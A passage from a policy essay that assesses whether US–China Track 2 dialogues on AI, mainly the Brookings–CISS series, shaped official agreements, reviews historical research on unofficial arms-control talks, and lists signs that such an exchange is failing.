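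The evidence supports at most a modest contribution by the dialogue. It probably showed Chinese officials early on that their own experts, including retired officers, could accept the principle. Diplomats then did the rest of the work on the statement, which, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, was not a formal agreement. Afterwards the influence ran the other way, because the presidents had made the subject safe for scholars to discuss. At the Dubai round, the teams discussed AI and nuclear weapons on the basis of the Lima understanding, and CISS said so openly.

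### Did they prepare the 2026 official dialogue?

The case that these exchanges led to official talks is weaker. Fu had called for official talks on AI in 2020, and in February 2024 China-US Focus published the claim that Track 2 channels had laid an important foundation for them. But many people were calling for official talks, and by 2026 the governments had already held one meeting, so they didn't need scholars to suggest another. Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model gave them a more urgent reason to meet again.

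The agenda hints more at the exchange's possible influence than the decision to meet does. The Dubai participants had worked through a threat from non-state actors in November 2025, and according to CISS (2026) they discussed the subject again in Munich in February. Bessent raised the same concern in May, but the IDAIS scientists had also raised it in April.

At the October event in Washington that China Daily covered, Kyle Chan of Brookings said it matters to have a "green light from the top in China". He was speaking of official talks, but his remark also applies to unofficial ones. If Chinese scholars speak more freely after their leaders approve a subject, a busy year of Track 2 meetings may result from official talks rather than cause them.

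### Telling influence from coincidence

When an idea appears in a dialogue and then in an official statement, the officials may have taken it from the dialogue, or they and the participants may both have taken it from somewhere else. Several questions help to tell which happened.

| Question | Nuclear understanding, 2024 | Official dialogue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the dialogue have the idea before the government did? | Yes for China, no for the United States | No; the governments had already met once |
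| Does the official text share an unusual detail with the talks? | Perhaps; both limit human control to the decision itself | No; the shared subjects were common ones |
| Is there a known route? | Summary reports to government, still unpublished | The same |
| Has an official who gains nothing from it confirmed the link? | Not publicly | Not publicly |
| Would it probably have happened anyway? | Possibly; Washington had pressed Beijing for a year | Very likely |

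An unusual detail is the most useful clue that officials have read an exchange's work, because two groups rarely come up with the same one separately. Qi Haotian of Peking University has drafted a message template that includes signs of faked evidence and a question about how sure the sender is. If the planned incident channel adopted this template, that would be strong evidence that an official had read it. A general agreement that AI should be safe would not be evidence of this.

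Participants' recollections should be checked against documents. Meserole told the webinar that the teams had waited a few years before they published anything, but Fu and Allen's essays came out 14 months after the first meeting. People misremember long projects without meaning to mislead, and claims of influence rest on the same memories. A centre that wants to show its influence later should keep dated copies of what it sent to officials, and ask them at the time whether it was useful.

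### What research on Track 2 talks has found

The best-studied case is Soviet and American scientists' work on arms control. The Pugwash conferences had brought scientists from both blocs together since 1957. At one in 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would make the arms race worse, because each side would build more missiles to get through the other's defences. Soviet participants were sceptical, and in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still argued for missile defences when he met President Johnson. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defences.

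In a 1992 article in *International Organization*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler traced this idea from a small community of American scientists and strategists into US policy, and from there to the Soviet Union through negotiations and unofficial meetings. His account gives scholars a real part in the treaty, but the idea had to gain acceptance in Washington before it could in Moscow. The Soviet government also had its own reasons to agree, since missile defences were expensive and did not work well.

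Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) looked at the Soviet side, using archives and interviews to compare policy on nuclear tests, missile defence and conventional forces under successive leaders. Evangelista found that unofficial contacts mattered most when Soviet scientists had access to the top leader. Access was hard to get in a closed system, but a leader they persuaded could act quickly. As Gorbachev opened up Soviet politics, more people could be heard, including opponents in the military, and good ideas became harder to turn into policy. By this reasoning, an exchange today may depend on one or two well-placed people in Beijing, while in Washington it can approach many people, none of whom can settle the matter alone.

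Research on China is more cautious. Alastair Iain Johnston asked in *The China Journal* in 1996 whether China's growing participation in arms control during the 1980s and 1990s reflected a change in its leaders' beliefs or only in their tactics. He looked for signs that would tell the two apart, such as whether China accepted real limits on its forces. Most of the evidence pointed to tactics, though he also saw a new community of Chinese arms control specialists forming. The Lima understanding would not pass his test, because no public evidence shows that China had to change anything in its nuclear forces to accept it.

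The closest precedent is a Track 1.5 series on nuclear weapons that American and Chinese experts and officials attended for about 15 years. David Santoro and Robert Gromoll reviewed it for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020). The Americans learned how Chinese specialists thought, and the Chinese developed more expertise. But Washington had hoped that the series would lead to regular official talks, which Beijing never accepted, and American government support ended in 2019.

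Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a RAND study of unofficial security talks in the Middle East and South Asia, helps to explain such results. Participants' views change first, and the ideas then have to spread among other experts, the press and politicians at home before they reach policy. Most of the talks Kaye examined did not reach the last stage. Brookings and CISS have clearly managed the first stage. CISS's pool of experts suggests some progress with the second in China, but there is less sign of it in Washington.

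All this research is biased towards talks that people remember. Scholars choose dialogues that lasted or that came before a treaty, and nobody keeps a list of those that met twice and produced nothing. Participants also write much of the literature. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that Concordia AI counts 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West. A researcher could now follow all of them from the start and compare the failures with the successes, which would teach more than another history of Pugwash.

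Organisers can at least copy what has worked in official channels. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw on precedents such as the two militaries' talks on safety at sea, and conclude that channels between the two countries last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both sides see some practical or strategic value in them. The Brookings–CISS dialogue meets the first and third conditions, but its scope has widened over the years. This may have kept it interesting, but it leaves less time for each subject.

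### Signs that an exchange is failing

An exchange can continue after it has stopped being useful, because cancelling it embarrasses both hosts and another round is easy to justify. Signs that it is no longer useful usually appear in the programme before anyone mentions them.

**The same people speak every time.** A steady core is an advantage, and Kahl praised the dialogue's "consistent teams". It becomes a problem when nobody new has joined for two or three years, or when the same person opens the same session each time. Organisers can check for this by counting new speakers. Working groups are a good way to bring people in because they give newcomers a job. Dong Ting joined the Brookings–CISS dialogue in 2023 through its working group on terms, and was moderating a session within a year.

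Participants who only read prepared statements don't need to meet in person, because they could email them. Before the first official talks, Hass and a co-author warned in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* against creating a forum for "ritual airing of grievances", and scholars can fall into the same habit. Scenarios help only while the outcome is uncertain. Lu Chuanying recalled that nearly everyone in the war games insisted on keeping humans in the loop. If every game ends with that answer, players are repeating it by rote, and the next scenario should make human control harder to maintain, for example by giving the commander two minutes to decide.

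**There is no joint text.** Some subjects are too sensitive for one, and paired documents can be more honest. But after several years, the two sides should be able to write at least one sentence that both accept now and would not have accepted at the start. If they cannot, they should ask whether they are learning anything. Public summaries that repeat the same phrase are also a warning sign. CISS reported better "mutual understanding" after each of the last three rounds, and an outsider could not tell from that phrase alone how the rounds differed.

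On the Chinese side, CISS has brought in younger fellows such as Dong and Sun, but the Americans named in published accounts are mostly established experts, several of them former officials. A dialogue that relies on people who left government years ago loses some of its access to officials with every change of administration. It cannot replace these people quickly because few young Americans have the language skills or the contacts.

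Organisers should also check whether officials are still paying attention. If the observers stop coming, or nobody asks for the summary report, the dialogue no longer has a route into policy, even though the conversation may have improved. A smaller working group on one question might then do more good for less money. If the partners decide to stop, they should agree a final text and keep the list of contacts, so that someone can restart the dialogue without having to find everyone again.
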